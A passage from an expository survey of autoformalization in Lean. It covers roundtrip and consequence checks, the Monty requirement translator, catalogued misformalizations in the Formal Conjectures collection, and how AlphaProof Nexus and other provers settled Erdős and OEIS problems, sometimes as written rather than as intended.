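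*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds another step. A model translates the new English version into formal language again, and a solver checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. The paper tests this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, written in first-order logic, which is a simpler language than Lean's.

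On the first pass, the two versions agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they disagreed, a model tried to find the faulty step and redo it, which raised agreement to between 79% and 86%. Agreement reached 91% for traffic law and 95% for wildlife law when GPT-5.2 translated the rules and Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the faulty step.

Agreement between a rule's formal versions was only a modest sign of faithfulness. A separate, small language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. In the pooled results from all the experiments, it found a serious mismatch for about 16% of the rules whose formal versions agreed and 29% of the rest. That model makes mistakes on legal text, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

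The method can't detect an error in the first step, however large, if the later steps are accurate. Suppose a model turns the extreme value theorem into the swapped version. An accurate back-translation says that for every point y in K there is a point x in K with f(y) at most f(x). Translating this accurately produces the swapped version again, so the two formal versions agree and the check passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for conditions that the first step drops. Disagreement between the formal versions shows that some step is unstable, but catching a stable error requires a comparison with the original sentence.

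### Tests on examples

A concrete case can expose a mistake that is hard to see in a formula. The empty set refutes the extreme value theorem when the theorem doesn't require a nonempty set, and the zero matrix refutes the faulty exercise about matrices. Trying to disprove a statement, as MechGeo's prover did, is a systematic way to look for such cases. But a counterexample to an open conjecture might refute the conjecture itself rather than reveal a mistake in its translation.

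Trivial statements have no counterexamples, so Mohammad and Sheikh test a translation's consequences instead. They have a language model propose claims that should or should not follow from the English theorem, then try to derive those claims from the formal version in Lean. For example, a translation of "continuous functions on closed intervals are uniformly continuous" that omitted "closed" would imply that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, which is false.

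This method caught 89.6% of the damaged statements, but only 66% of those with a wrong type, such as natural numbers in place of integers. On 384 pairs with translations by a real model, it agreed with experts nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other. It missed an error in which the model had stated a theorem about groups for monoids, a more general structure, because every consequence it tested gave the same result for both versions.

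The method also treats two statements as equivalent if Lean can prove that each implies the other, which is possible for any two theorems that Lean can prove separately. In principle, a method with a perfect prover would therefore treat the faithful and swapped versions of the extreme value theorem as equivalent. The actual method can distinguish them only when its proof search, which stops after 30 seconds, fails to find such proofs.

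With software, a program can run the examples. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, which translates English requirements for Java code into formal ones. A language model writes five candidates, and an automatic tester runs the code to see which ones hold. A model also describes each candidate in English and compares the description with the original requirement, clause by clause, to check that nothing is missing or added. In one task, a list must contain a new element at the position where the user inserted it. The clause comparison showed that one candidate left out insertions at the end of the list, which are also valid.

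A requirement that fails its tests may still be faithful to the English, because the code may have a bug. Monty therefore keeps the best candidate that passes and the best one that fails. If no candidate matches the English well enough, it gives no answer. On the main set of 416 tasks, 75.0% of the first answers from Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, were correct, compared with 91.6% of the answers that Monty returned with the same model. The benefit was smaller with stronger models. On 96 of the tasks, the share of correct answers rose from 88.5% to 95.6% with GPT-5.5 and from 90.6% to 92.6% with Claude Opus 4.8.

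Monty did much worse on 66 requirements that the researchers had deliberately made false or misleading. Its answers were correct 61.3% of the time with gpt-oss and 22.7% with Qwen2.5-Coder. Liu and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to write requirements that look valid. This is a serious weakness if the translation is meant to test whether a claim is true.

### Questions to the user

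When both candidates survive, Monty looks for an input on which they differ and asks the user what should happen. In the list example, the candidates differ when the new element is "null", Java's marker for a missing value. The user only has to answer for that case and doesn't need to read either formula.

Asking a question can settle an ambiguity that checking against the English sentence can't, because the sentence allows both readings. This doesn't help if neither candidate translation expresses the intended meaning, and Monty compares only two candidates. The system also has to detect that it needs to ask, which Astra usually failed to do when context was missing.

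There is little evidence for this step. On the 416 main tasks, it came up nine times with each of two models. The final answer was correct in all nine cases with gpt-oss and in seven with Qwen2.5-Coder. A program that had the correct formal requirement answered the questions in place of real users, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably people would answer them.

### What the newest models changed

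In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave their 227 statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. Astra's translations compiled for 94.3% of the statements and Opus's for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, this time as the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations. It had earlier accepted 20.7% of the translations it had produced itself without tools.

That leaves gaps of 11.0 and 12.8 points, but few of the rejected translations seem to contain real errors. The review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found one error among Astra's 25 rejected translations and three among Opus's 29. In one pair, the two models had written identical text, but GPT-5.2 gave one copy 10 and the other 2. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine pairs where GPT-5.2 had graded them differently.

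The same judge can be useful for a weak translator and misleading for a strong one. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose f and m are both 10%. If 300 of 1,000 translations are wrong, the judge rejects 270 of them and 70 of the 700 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 of them and 99 of the 990 faithful ones, so only 8% of its rejections are correct.

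Nobody audited the newest models' accepted translations. If 4% of them were wrong, as in the expert's sample from the older system, about 90% of the 227 statements would still have a faithful translation. But a strong model's remaining errors may be the subtle ones a judge is most likely to miss. Opus also reviewed its own rejected translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the improvement is too large for these problems to explain, and it matches the progress on short PDDL tasks. For undergraduate statements, most of the gap that the older systems showed has closed.

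Some of the remaining disagreements come from the textbooks. The researchers flagged 18 of the 227 statements as false, incomplete or unclear in the form given to the models. Two of them, about when the product of two spaces is compact, fail if one of the spaces is empty. Astra translated both literally, which produced false Lean statements, while Opus added the missing condition. GPT-5.2 gave the literal versions a score of 10 and rejected the repaired ones. Readers need the literal version to check the textbook and the repaired one to build on the theorem, so a translator should flag any such change.

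## Formal Conjectures: 291 corrected statements

A counterexample to the Lean version of an open conjecture may disprove the conjecture or may only reveal a mistake in the translation. *Formal Conjectures* is the collection that supplied AlphaProof's 100 test statements. Its maintainers regularly have to work out which has happened, and they have published a count of the mistakes they corrected.

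*Formal Conjectures* contains 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. The rest include research problems already solved on paper, textbook exercises and short tests of new definitions. One problem often has several statements, such as a special case and a more general version, so the number of distinct open problems is smaller. When the collection had 2,615 statements, half came from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom catalogs on a website. The next largest sources were Wikipedia and Ben Green's list.

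Anyone can submit a statement after signing Google's contributor agreement, according to Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute*. Firsching (2025), who leads the project, counted 43 contributors, some of them new to Lean. Early contributors wrote everything by hand, but most now use AI tools. Every submission still needs review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics.

### Three levels and six types

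The maintainers sort misformalizations into three levels, according to where the mistake arose, and divide the levels into six types.

| Level | Type | What went wrong | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The translator dropped a condition or put "for every" and "there is" in the wrong places | 140 |
| Translation | Semantic | The translator overlooked how Lean or its library defines something | 103 |
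| Translation | Syntactic | Lean grouped the symbols differently from what the translator meant | 9 |
| Underspecified source | Implicit conventions | The source left out something that experts take for granted | 23 |
| Wrong source | Reporting | The problem changed as later texts repeated it | 15 |
| Wrong source | Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical error | 1 |

Of the 291 corrections, 252 (86.6%) fixed errors made in translation. The other 39, about one in seven, fixed mistakes that began in the informal source, which left something unstated in 23 cases (7.9%) and was wrong in 16 (5.5%).

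Erdős Problem 944 is an example of misrepresentation. It asks whether graphs with a certain property exist for every number of colors k from 4 up. The Lean version fixed the set of vertices before choosing k, so the same vertices had to work for every k. A set of three vertices can't work, because no graph on three vertices needs four colors. The correction lets each graph have its own vertices.

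The Lean definition of polynomial growth contained a semantic error. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements reachable in n steps is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The Lean version also required this for n = 0, where one element, the identity, is reachable but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. If d is 0, the bound is a constant, and only finite groups satisfy it. The definition therefore excluded every infinite group, including the integers, until someone changed "every n" to "every n above 0".

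The wording of Erdős Problem 918, about infinite graphs, changed as it was restated. In a 1968 paper, Erdős and András Hajnal required that certain subgraphs need at most a countably infinite number of colors. Erdős omitted "at most" in a paper a year later, and a draft Lean version required exactly that number. No graph can meet this requirement for all its subgraphs, because a subgraph with no edges needs only one color. The only error of the mathematical type is in Erdős Problem 728, whose published wording made the question trivial.

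Formalization has also improved some of the sources. Erdős Problem 978 asks whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If one such power divides every value, the answer is no. After several attempts to state the problem in Lean, the website added a condition to exclude this case.

### Why 291 is not an error rate

The 291 cases are mistakes that people or machines found and the maintainers then fixed. The count excludes undiscovered mistakes, so mistakes that are easy to spot are more likely to be included. A Lean expert can often recognize a misplaced quantifier without knowing the field, but may need a specialist to spot an error in the source itself. The true share of source errors could therefore be higher than 5.5%.

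Dividing 291 by the size of the collection doesn't give a reliable correction rate. The project's paper gave the same count when there were 2,615 statements, so the rate would be 11%, but with 7,559 statements it would be 4%. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives a newer count of 511 merged fixes as of October 2, 2026, but it puts the collection at only 3,604 statements, so it may count statements differently.

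The project's paper cites four separate corrections to one statement, Erdős Problem 128. The website had written "subgraph" where Erdős wrote "induced subgraph", which keeps all the edges between its chosen vertices. The maintainers count this as an implicit convention but acknowledge it could be a reporting error. The same statement also had a misplaced quantifier and a wrong inequality.

### A misplaced bracket in Erdős Problem 1054

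Adding up the divisors of a number m, starting with the smallest, gives a series of running totals. The divisors of 4 are 1, 2 and 4, so its running totals are 1, 3 and 7. Problem 1054 defines f(n) as the smallest m that has n among its running totals, so f(7) = 4, and f(6) = 5 because 1 + 5 = 6.

The numbers 2 and 5 never appear as totals. Every total starts with 1, and the next divisor is at least 2, which rules out a total of 2. Three or more divisors add up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so a total of 5 would have to be 1 + 4, but any number divisible by 4 is also divisible by 2.

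One part of the problem asks whether the ratio f(n)/n has an infinite limit superior, which means that it exceeds every bound somewhere. The central line in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1054* was equivalent to this:

`atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)`

"atTop.limsup" takes the limit superior as n grows, and "fun n ↦" introduces the sequence it applies to. "EReal" is the real numbers plus positive and negative infinity, and ⊤ is positive infinity. Because the bracket closes after "= ⊤", each term of the sequence is the claim "f(n)/n is infinite" instead of the number f(n)/n.

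Lean orders false below true, so it can take the limit superior of a sequence of claims. The result is true if infinitely many of the claims are true. Here, each claim is that f(n)/n is infinite. Since f(n)/n is always finite, every claim is false and the answer to the formal question is no.

The correction moves the bracket:

`atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤`

The corrected Lean statement first takes the limit superior of the ratios, and the question is then whether it is infinite. According to *Erdős Problem #1054* (2026), Principia Math announced in June 2026 that it had proved the answer is yes, with a Lean version of the proof that assumes two classical results. A prover working on the faulty statement could have found a short, valid proof that the answer is no, but that proof would not have applied to the real question.

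The statement also requires a set A that contains almost all natural numbers (density 1), but never uses A. The requirement appears to be left over from the previous part of the problem, where A matters. It is harmless here because the set of all natural numbers qualifies, but a reader comparing the Lean code with the English might stop at this clause and miss the bracket.

### Polynomials whose coefficients must all be odd

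The definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients originally read:

`∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)`

In words, the coefficient of xⁱ in f is odd for every natural number i. No polynomial meets this definition, although it looks like a direct translation. Mathlib gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its degree are 0, which is even. For example, the polynomial 3x + 1 has coefficients 1, 3, 0, 0, 0 and so on.

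An early version of the project's paper shows this repair:

`∀ i ∈ f.support, Odd (f.coeff i)`

The "support" is the set of powers whose coefficients are not 0, so 3x + 1 now qualifies. Unfortunately, so does x² + 1, whose coefficients are 1, 0 and 1, because the definition skips the 0 in the middle. The latest version of the paper has a different repair:

`∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)`

This checks every power up to the degree of the polynomial. It accepts 3x + 1 and rejects x² + 1. The original definition admitted too few polynomials, and the first repair admitted too many.

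No polynomial satisfies the original definition of having odd coefficients, so a theorem that uses it can be too weak or too strong. "Every polynomial with odd coefficients has property P" is trivially true whatever P is, and "Some polynomial with odd coefficients has property P" is always false. Either theorem could look correct to a reviewer who didn't read the definition.

### Green's Problem 58 and "sufficiently large"

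Problem 58 on Green's list concerns two sets, A and B, of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. Green asks whether there must be a member of A and a member of B whose sum is composite.

Google DeepMind's *Ben Green's Open Problem 58* shows the statement before its correction. It began:

`∀ᵉ (N ≥ (1 : ℕ)) (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N),`

This means "for every N of at least 1, and for all subsets A and B of the numbers from 1 to N". The next part required A and B to have at least N^0.49 members each. The last part stated the conclusion:

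`∃ m ∈ A + B, m.Composite`

In other words, some m in the set of sums is composite. All three parts follow Green's wording, but the statement is false. If N = 1, both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

Excluding N = 1 wouldn't be enough. If N = 4, the sets need at least 4^0.49 members, or about 1.97, so two are sufficient. With A = {1, 3} and B = {2, 4}, the sums are 3, 5, 5 and 7, all of them prime. Nobody would regard this as a solution to Green's problem, because mathematicians understand such questions to be about large N. The correction writes this convention into the first line:

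`∀ᶠ (N : ℕ) in Filter.atTop,`

The small f means "for all N from some point on". The rest of the statement quantifies over A and B as before, and small counterexamples no longer refute it. The maintainers classify the mistake as an implicit convention because Green's text is accurate for its intended readers.

### An audit of 100 statements

An audit of the 100 statements used to compare AlphaProof with newer systems found that 14 were unfaithful. This gives a better estimate of the error rate, because the maintainers had drawn the 100 at random from all the statements not marked as open research problems. Seven of the 14 differed from the intended statement but were at least as hard to prove, four were unprovable, and three were too weak.

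Finding 14 faulty statements in a random sample of this size is compatible with a true rate of roughly 8% to 22% in the release sampled. Later corrections should have lowered that rate. The rate could be higher among open conjectures, because they have no proofs that would expose an impossible statement. Half of the sample consists of tests, basic facts and textbook problems, many of which already have such proofs in Lean.

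The four unprovable statements cap any score at 96%, and the three weak ones could raise a score by up to three points. Neither effect changes the overall result, since the best system proved 68%, though a difference of two or three points between systems means little. Proving one of the seven shifted statements is still a real achievement, but it doesn't prove the theorem described in English.

### What a prover reveals and what it rewards

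A prover tends to expose a formal translation that makes a true theorem false, but it gets credit for proving a translation that is too weak. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) documents both effects in miniF2F, a popular set of competition problems. It identifies 16 statements that are impossible to prove and others so simplified that a prover gets full credit for solving a much easier problem.

A system can also earn a reward by disproving a false translation of an open problem. A disproof of a conjecture is normally as good a result as a proof, so a system that disproves the faulty versions of Problem 1054 or Problem 58 appears to have settled an open question. Provers have solved several Erdős problems, including 124 and 728, as they were written and not as Erdős intended. The maintainers therefore check whether each result on an open conjecture settles the intended problem. A suspiciously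 short proof or a tiny counterexample is a warning that it may not.

The seven shifted statements in the audit are harder to detect this way. Proving one takes at least as much work as proving the intended theorem, so the proof may not look too short or too easy. A reader has to compare the statement with its source.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives a way to find some weak statements. If a problem has a single correct answer but a prover can prove the Lean version with two different answers, the translation must be wrong. The researchers tried this on 626 problems from competitions and a standard mathematics test. The method flagged 1.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's translations and 5.4% of those from three open translation models.

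Two language models then judged the flagged statements from the open models. Both rated 187 of them (83.1%) unfaithful and 17 (7.6%) faithful. When the researchers told the judges that two answers had passed and asked why, both changed their verdicts on all 17. The method needs a prover strong enough to prove a wrong answer, and it doesn't apply to yes-or-no conjectures, since a claim and its negation can't both be proved in Lean.

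### Expert review and test lemmas

Human reviewers can catch a missing convention or a badly chosen definition before anyone spends time on a proof, but they can also miss small details in code that compiles. The mathematician Terence Tao described such a case from another Lean project in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026). GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had translated an inequality using natural-number division instead of real division. Lean rounds 3/2 down to 1 in the natural numbers, so n^(3/2) became n. AlphaProof quickly proved the faulty inequality. Tao thought he was probably at fault for not reviewing the translation carefully enough.

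Test lemmas check whether a new definition behaves as expected in simple cases. For the odd-coefficient definition, a test that 3x + 1 qualifies would have exposed the original mistake, and a test that x² + 1 does not qualify would have exposed the faulty repair. A definition therefore needs tests for what it should exclude as well as what it should include.

In the release with 2,615 statements, 467 were tests, and 393 of those had proofs. The other 74 had not yet confirmed anything. Even well-chosen tests can miss errors, as Problem 1054 shows. Its file included tests that f is undefined at 2 and 5, where the Lean function returns 0. Both tests are correct, but they could not catch the misplaced bracket in the theorem because they check only the definition of f.

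### Provers and language models as reviewers

AlphaProof runs on new submissions before the maintainers accept them and regularly attempts to prove or disprove statements across the collection. Most of the results that people have inspected revealed misformalizations. These attempts can catch errors of every type, including errors in the source, but only when AlphaProof can prove or disprove the faulty statement. If that statement is still very hard, or its smallest counterexample is enormous, the attempt fails just as it would on a faithful one.

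Someone also has to decide whether a counterexample reveals an error in the Lean code, reveals an error in the source or answers a mathematical question. AlphaProof found the counterexample n = 10003 and m = 10005 to a remark about Erdős Problem 730, which Firsching presented as a success for the system.

Language models can compare a statement with its source even when no prover can settle it. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* tested this on 50 statements that people had already written and reviewed, using Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again. The models found translation mistakes in 11 statements. In another seven, the source paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers confirmed and fixed the problems before releasing the dataset, and nobody has reported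 another misformalization since.

More than a fifth of the reviewed statements contained translation mistakes, which is strong evidence for adding model checks to human review. This doesn't show how many mistakes both the human reviewers and the models missed. Outside teams have since proved 40 of the 50 statements, so those 40 goals were possible, but they may still be weaker than intended.

*AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize part of the theory of machine learning, reports three false goals that survived several rounds of checking by the AI working on them. One of them used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve. This works if the curve falls steadily from the rectangle's top left corner, but this curve could rise and fall. The AI kept leaving the proof unfinished and proposing larger and larger rewrites. A person eventually showed that the goals were wrong by constructing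 counterexamples. The researchers recommend rereading the statement when attempts to prove it repeatedly fail.

### Frozen versions

The maintainers also publish frozen releases, which keep the statements and the versions of Lean and Mathlib fixed. Without these releases, a system's score could rise because someone had corrected an impossible statement or because Mathlib had gained a helpful theorem. An update to Mathlib can also change what an existing statement means.

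Freezing a release makes results comparable but preserves its mistakes. The maintainers correct statements only in the next numbered release, where the test set has the same problems but some may be worded differently. Anyone reporting a score therefore has to name both the test set and the release. For a second set of 100 open problems, the maintainers stopped sampling at random and chose problems partly based on how confident they were that the Lean statements were correct.

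## Erdős problems solved as they were written

In early 2026, Google DeepMind ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then in *Formal Conjectures*. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that it settled nine of them. In two cases, its first proof answered a question that Erdős probably hadn't meant to ask. Erdős died in 1996, so mathematicians had to infer what he meant. There were similar doubts about two results from other AI systems, on Problem 124 in November 2025 and Problem 728 in January 2026.

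### How AlphaProof Nexus works

In AlphaProof Nexus, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro revises a Lean proof in response to error messages and can write only between markers in the file. One kind of marker surrounds the proof, where the model can add its own definitions and lemmas. Another kind surrounds a value that the model can choose. Problem 125 is a yes-or-no question, so the model can set the answer to True or False but can't edit the question.

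The model works in episodes, each a series of edits. If the proof still has gaps at the end of an episode, the model leaves comments in the file about what it has learned, and the next episode starts from there. The basic version of the system runs several copies of this loop independently.

In the full version, the model can also send a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. The full version also runs ten copies of the loop, which share their unfinished proofs. Lean can't measure how close these proofs are to success, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks them, and the copies mostly continue from the highest-ranked ones.

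In one run on Problem 125, the model set the answer to False and split the proof into lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them but failed on the fourth, which contained most of the difficulty. The model broke that lemma into smaller steps, and after several more edits AlphaProof proved the rest.

The system had up to 3,000 episodes for each statement. A solution cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the 344 statements that the system couldn't settle.

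The basic version also solved all nine statements when the researchers later tried it on them. The full version was two to five times cheaper on Problems 125 and 138 but about twice as expensive on the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic version with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. Because the researchers tested only statements the full version had already solved, they don't know how many of the 353 the basic version would have settled. Still, the result suggests anyone with access to a strong language model and Lean can now run such a search, which makes the quality of the statements more important.

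### Problem 125 and the meaning of "density"

Let A be the set of whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3. A begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13. Let B be the same kind of set in base 4, beginning 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17. Problem 125 is to determine whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B have positive density among the whole numbers.

The natural density of a set of positive whole numbers is the limit, if there is one, of the proportion of numbers up to N that belong to the set as N grows. The even numbers have natural density 1/2. Some sets have no natural density because the proportion never settles. For example, numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up exactly one-ninth of the numbers up to 999 but more than half of the numbers up to 1,999, and the proportion keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9 as N grows. The bottom of this range is called the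 lower density and the top is called the upper density.

AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof that took "density" to mean natural density. Under that reading, the answer is no if the proportion either approaches zero or has no limit. The answer could therefore be no even for a set that is quite common, such as the numbers whose first digit is 1.

The amended question was whether the sums have positive lower density. The system solved this version too, and the answer is again no. This result is stronger, because a set whose lower density is zero can't have a positive natural density.

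The new proof relies on powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. Dividing a member of A by 243 leaves a remainder with at most five digits in base 3, all of them 0 or 1, so the remainder is at most 121, just under half of 243. Dividing a member of B by 256 leaves a remainder of at most 85, just under a third of 256. The two remainders add up to at most 206, about 85% of 243.

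If the two powers were exactly equal, we could cut the whole numbers into numbered blocks of that length. A block could contain sums only if its own number was a sum, and then only in about its first five-sixths (1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6). The density of sums at the larger scale would therefore be at most about five-sixths of the density at the smaller one.

The powers are never exactly equal, but their ratio can come as close to 1 as the proof requires. Each step needs to lower the density by only 1% or more, because repeating the step at larger and larger scales brings the density as close to zero as one likes.

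The proportion could rise again between those scales, so the proof leaves open whether the upper density is also zero, as participants in the problem's online discussion pointed out.

### Problem 741, where the answer depends on the reading

The first part of Problem 741 concerns a set A whose sums of two members have positive density. Can one always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part have positive density too?

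| Meaning of "density" | Answer |
|---|---|
| Natural density | No |
| Upper density | Yes |
| Lower density | Unknown as of August 2026 |

AlphaProof Nexus found both known answers, beginning with the "no". A variation on a set it built for the second part of the problem shows why the natural-density version fails. The variation contains all the positive whole numbers except 551 to 1,200, with 1,000 kept, and 55,001 to 120,000, with 100,000 kept. The pattern continues with numbers about a hundred times larger each time.

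Sums of two remaining numbers still cover everything from 2 up, so their natural density is 1. But a sum between 1,101 and 1,200 has to include 1,000, because it needs a number above 550 and 1,000 is the only remaining number between 550 and 1,200. However one splits the set in two, only one part gets 1,000, so the other has no sums in this range. The same thing happens between 110,001 and 120,000, and at every later stage. At least one part must miss infinitely many of these ranges. Each time, its proportion of sums drops by about a twelfth, so it can't approach a positive limit.

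Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, then observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density. After the researchers changed the statement, the system proved that the answer is yes. Its method assigns the members of A to the two parts in alternating stretches. Each stretch is so much longer than everything before it that, by its end, one part accounts for nearly all of the sums so far. If A is sparse, showing this takes an extra counting argument. Each part therefore repeatedly accounts for a high proportion of the sums, which is enough for upper density. The method doesn't guarantee that the proportion stays high throughout, as lower density requires.

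The three readings are different problems, and a reader cannot be certain from the original sentence which one Erdős meant.

### Nine statements and seven problems

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) trace the nine solved statements to only seven numbered problems, four of which they consider unambiguously resolved. Their paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, describes a later benchmark from the research group Epoch AI.

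| Problem | What AlphaProof Nexus settled | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 26 | A variant by another mathematician | Resolved |
| 125 | The lower-density question | Resolved |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |
| 152 | The whole problem | Resolved |
| 741 | Both parts, with upper density in the first | Marked solved, but depends on the reading |
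| 846 | The whole problem | Resolved |

Two of the nine statements come from Problem 12, although solving its second part also solves the first. The harder third part is still open. For Problem 138, the system proved that the difference between consecutive van der Waerden numbers grows without limit. These numbers describe how long a list of whole numbers, each colored with one of two colors, has to be before it must contain evenly spaced numbers of one color. The problem's main question is still open.

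The original question in Problem 26 already had a simple counterexample. The variant was a weaker claim, so disproving it was a stronger result than disproving the original.

*Formal Conjectures* lists parts and variants of problems separately, so none of these partial results involves a mistranslation. But a reader who hears that an AI solved nine Erdős problems will probably assume it solved all nine in full, even though a faithful formal goal can cover only part of a problem.

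### Green's Problem 57

When the author of a problem is alive, people can ask what it means. Problem 57 on Ben Green's list asks whether two collections of functions with a quadratic structure are the same. The functions assign a number to each element of an abelian group, a set with an operation that behaves like addition. AlphaProof Nexus solved the problem for real-valued functions, and Green explained that he had intended complex-valued ones.

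The system couldn't immediately solve the intended version. A numerical calculation then suggested a counterexample in a group with three elements, the remainders 0, 1 and 2 after division by 3. Because computers round decimals in such calculations, this was evidence but not proof. The researchers wrote a new Lean statement that this example disproves the complex version, and the system proved it, so the two collections are different.

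The first proof was valid and answered a reasonable question, but not the one Green had asked. Correcting the goal took a message from Green. Solving the corrected problem also required a new idea, the three-element example, so the first proof had not effectively solved Green's problem.

### Testing sequences before trying to prove conjectures

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists number sequences along with facts and conjectures about them. Tsoukalas and colleagues collected 2,649 of its open conjectures and had Gemini choose 500 that looked interesting but were not famous. A Gemini-based system translated these 500 into Lean. The researchers dropped eight after a Lean upgrade, leaving 492.

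Before AlphaProof Nexus could try to prove a conjecture, it had to prove test lemmas showing that the Lean definition of the sequence produced its first few terms. For example, sequence A051293 counts the nonempty subsets of the numbers from 1 to n whose average is a whole number. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the counts are 1, 2, 5 and 8. If a translator calculated the average with Lean's natural-number division, which rounds down, every average would come out as a whole number. The counts would then be 1, 3, 7 and 15, and the test would fail at the second term.

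These tests take little effort and catch the mistakes that are hardest to see when reading the code. But, like the tests for Problem 1054, they check only the definition, so people also reviewed the results by hand. The reviewers found that 44 of the proved conjectures were correctly translated and had not been proved before. That count includes only proofs that passed the review, so it can't be used to estimate how often the translations were wrong.

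A later experiment used the same 492 statements without a new review. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a message to a mailing list for sequence enthusiasts, Adamczewski (2026) announced that the best general-purpose model had settled 147 of them with a budget of $50 per attempt. Across all experiments, models had settled 160. He warned that some translations might be unfaithful and asked readers to check them.

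Within six hours, readers had found two false disproofs. In the first, the system had confused two sequences. The second concerned a conjecture that a certain sequence is defined for every positive whole number n. The Lean version also allowed n = 0, which the system used as its "counterexample". Another reader noted that the French word for "positive" includes zero, so translators can get even this word wrong.

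A different AI, which had access to the OEIS entry, had written a plain-English explanation of the second disproof and pointed out that the conjecture was only about positive numbers. The system that found the disproof was only trying to prove or disprove the Lean statement. Comparing the result with the source was enough to catch the error, but this happened after the disproof had been recorded as a success on the benchmark.

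Adamczewski recommends skepticism about any conjecture that a model settles for less than $5. The two false disproofs each cost about a dollar or less. He says the rule is based on a vague impression, and it can catch only mistakes that make a problem easier. He also expects fewer translation errors in these conjectures than in most areas of mathematics, because they mainly involve whole numbers and simple operations.

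### Problem 124: the easier of two questions

Problem 124 is closely related to Problem 125. It concerns sets of bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. (With only 3 and 4, the total is the 5/6 that appeared in Problem 125.) The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of the bases in such a set, with each power used at most once.

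The answer is easy to prove if the number 1 counts as a power of every base. In order, the powers of 3, 4 and 7 are

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Each number in the list is at most one more than the sum of all the numbers before it. For instance, the numbers before 16 add up to 26, and the numbers before 27 add up to 42. As long as this continues, the totals have no gaps. If the numbers before 16 can produce every total up to 26, adding 16 extends the range to 42.

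It always continues because, for each base d, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), and these sums total at least x − 1 over all the bases. The proof therefore covers every positive whole number, not only the large ones.

In the much harder version, the problem is to determine whether the sums still reach every large number when they can't use 1, or more generally the first few powers of each base. The bases must then have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. The list now begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and the argument fails at the first step because no combination makes 1 or 2.

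In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's Aristotle to prove the easier version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. Nguyễn (2025) announced the result on the Lean community's forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems needed to confirm the statement before anyone got too excited. He also asked whether the literature already contained a solution.

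According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement mistakenly included an extra condition, which made the theorem too weak. Aristotle's proof didn't use the condition, so it also proved the statement without it. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev as believing that the result was a faithful version of a stronger form of the conjecture on the website.

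The website's wording led to a different problem. Bloom explained in the forum thread that Erdős had posed two versions of the question. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper he wrote with three coauthors, and Aristotle's proof did not seem to apply to it. Erdős posed the easier one by himself, in two fairly obscure problem collections published in 1997.

Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder question both times and written it down incorrectly. He called this pure speculation and gave some evidence against it. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which weakly suggests its authors had overlooked it. If so, Erdős could have meant to ask the easier question.

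Bloom also warned against reading much into the problem having been open for nearly 30 years. He had added it to his website without trying to solve it, and he doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a December 2025 guest post for the Xena Project blog, Alexeev partly attributes the recent progress to the website, which introduced many people to problems they had never heard of and turned out to be able to solve.

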